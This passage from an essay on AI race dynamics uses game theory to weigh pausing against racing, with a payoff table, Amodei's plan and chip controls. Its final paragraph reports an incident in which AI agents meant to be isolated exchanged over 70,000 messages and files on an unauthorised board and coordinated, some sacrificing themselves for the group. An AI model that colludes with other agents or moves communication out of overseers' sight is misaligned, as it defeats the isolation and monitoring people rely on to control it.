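*Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The model distinguishes four situations: both sides are happy to pause, both race, both prefer a pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In his plan, Amodei seems to expect the last of these. In the model, a stronger belief that the race could end in catastrophe stops the laggard's sprint, but cutting its supply of chips does not. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing deserves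 more attention than Amodei gave it. Chip controls could still gain time, but they also strengthen the Chinese view that pacing is a weapon.

### Is it a coordination failure at all?

Some people object that AI developers don't need to be rescued from the race. Many developers expect to gain from AI and think the danger is small. If they all prefer the race to a slowdown, the race is what game theorists call a deadlock, not a coordination failure.

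This depends on how dangerous each racer thinks the race is. Suppose a company values its expected reward from AGI at 10 and a disaster at −50. If everyone slowed down for a year, the chance of disaster would halve, but the company's expected reward would fall by a tenth.

| Chance of disaster if all race | Company's payoff if all race | Company's payoff if all slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 8.7 |
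| 10% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 3.1 |

With these made-up values, a company prefers the slowdown if it estimates the danger at more than about 3.3%. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of 10% or more put them in the lower rows, which fits what they say they want. Trump's remarks fit the top row. So the objection is right that the racers may not all be in the same position, and that a meeting where they simply agreed to trust each other might fail.

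They might still all be able to do better. In the table, a company that puts the danger at 10% gains 2.1 from a slowdown, while one that puts it at 1% loses 0.7. If the worried company could give the other something worth 1, both would prefer the slowdown. A country might offer another access to chips or a guaranteed share of AI's benefits. Amodei's plan would instead reduce China's access to chips, because he fears what an authoritarian government would do with them. That fear may be justified, but the plan removes one of the most obvious things the United States could trade.

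The worried companies also disagree about how much restraint they want. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If he had called it only infeasible, he would be describing a coordination failure over whether to build more powerful AI. Calling it undesirable too suggests that he would want to keep building, though more slowly, even if everyone could stop. Zvi asks him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether the leaders of the race want to end it or only make it safer.

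Even if every company in the race did prefer to continue, people outside it would share the danger without having chosen it. A deal among the companies would serve only the companies, so everyone else would need laws that made the companies take account of that danger. In that case, Casar and Sanders's approach would be closer to the right remedy than a meeting of chief executives.

### What AI itself has contributed

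So far there is no well-documented case of rival AI companies or governments using AI to find a compromise or inspect one another. People wrote the essays, signed the accord and did METR's interviews. AI may have helped with drafting and analysis, but nobody has shown that it helped people reach an agreement they would otherwise have missed.

AI's effect on speed is better documented. METR's researchers thought much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI's help. AI also contributed to the change of mood, though nobody intended it to. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He also argues that current models are worth pausing to study because they misbehave in ways that earlier ones couldn't.

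That attack was also the year's most striking example of coordination between AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.
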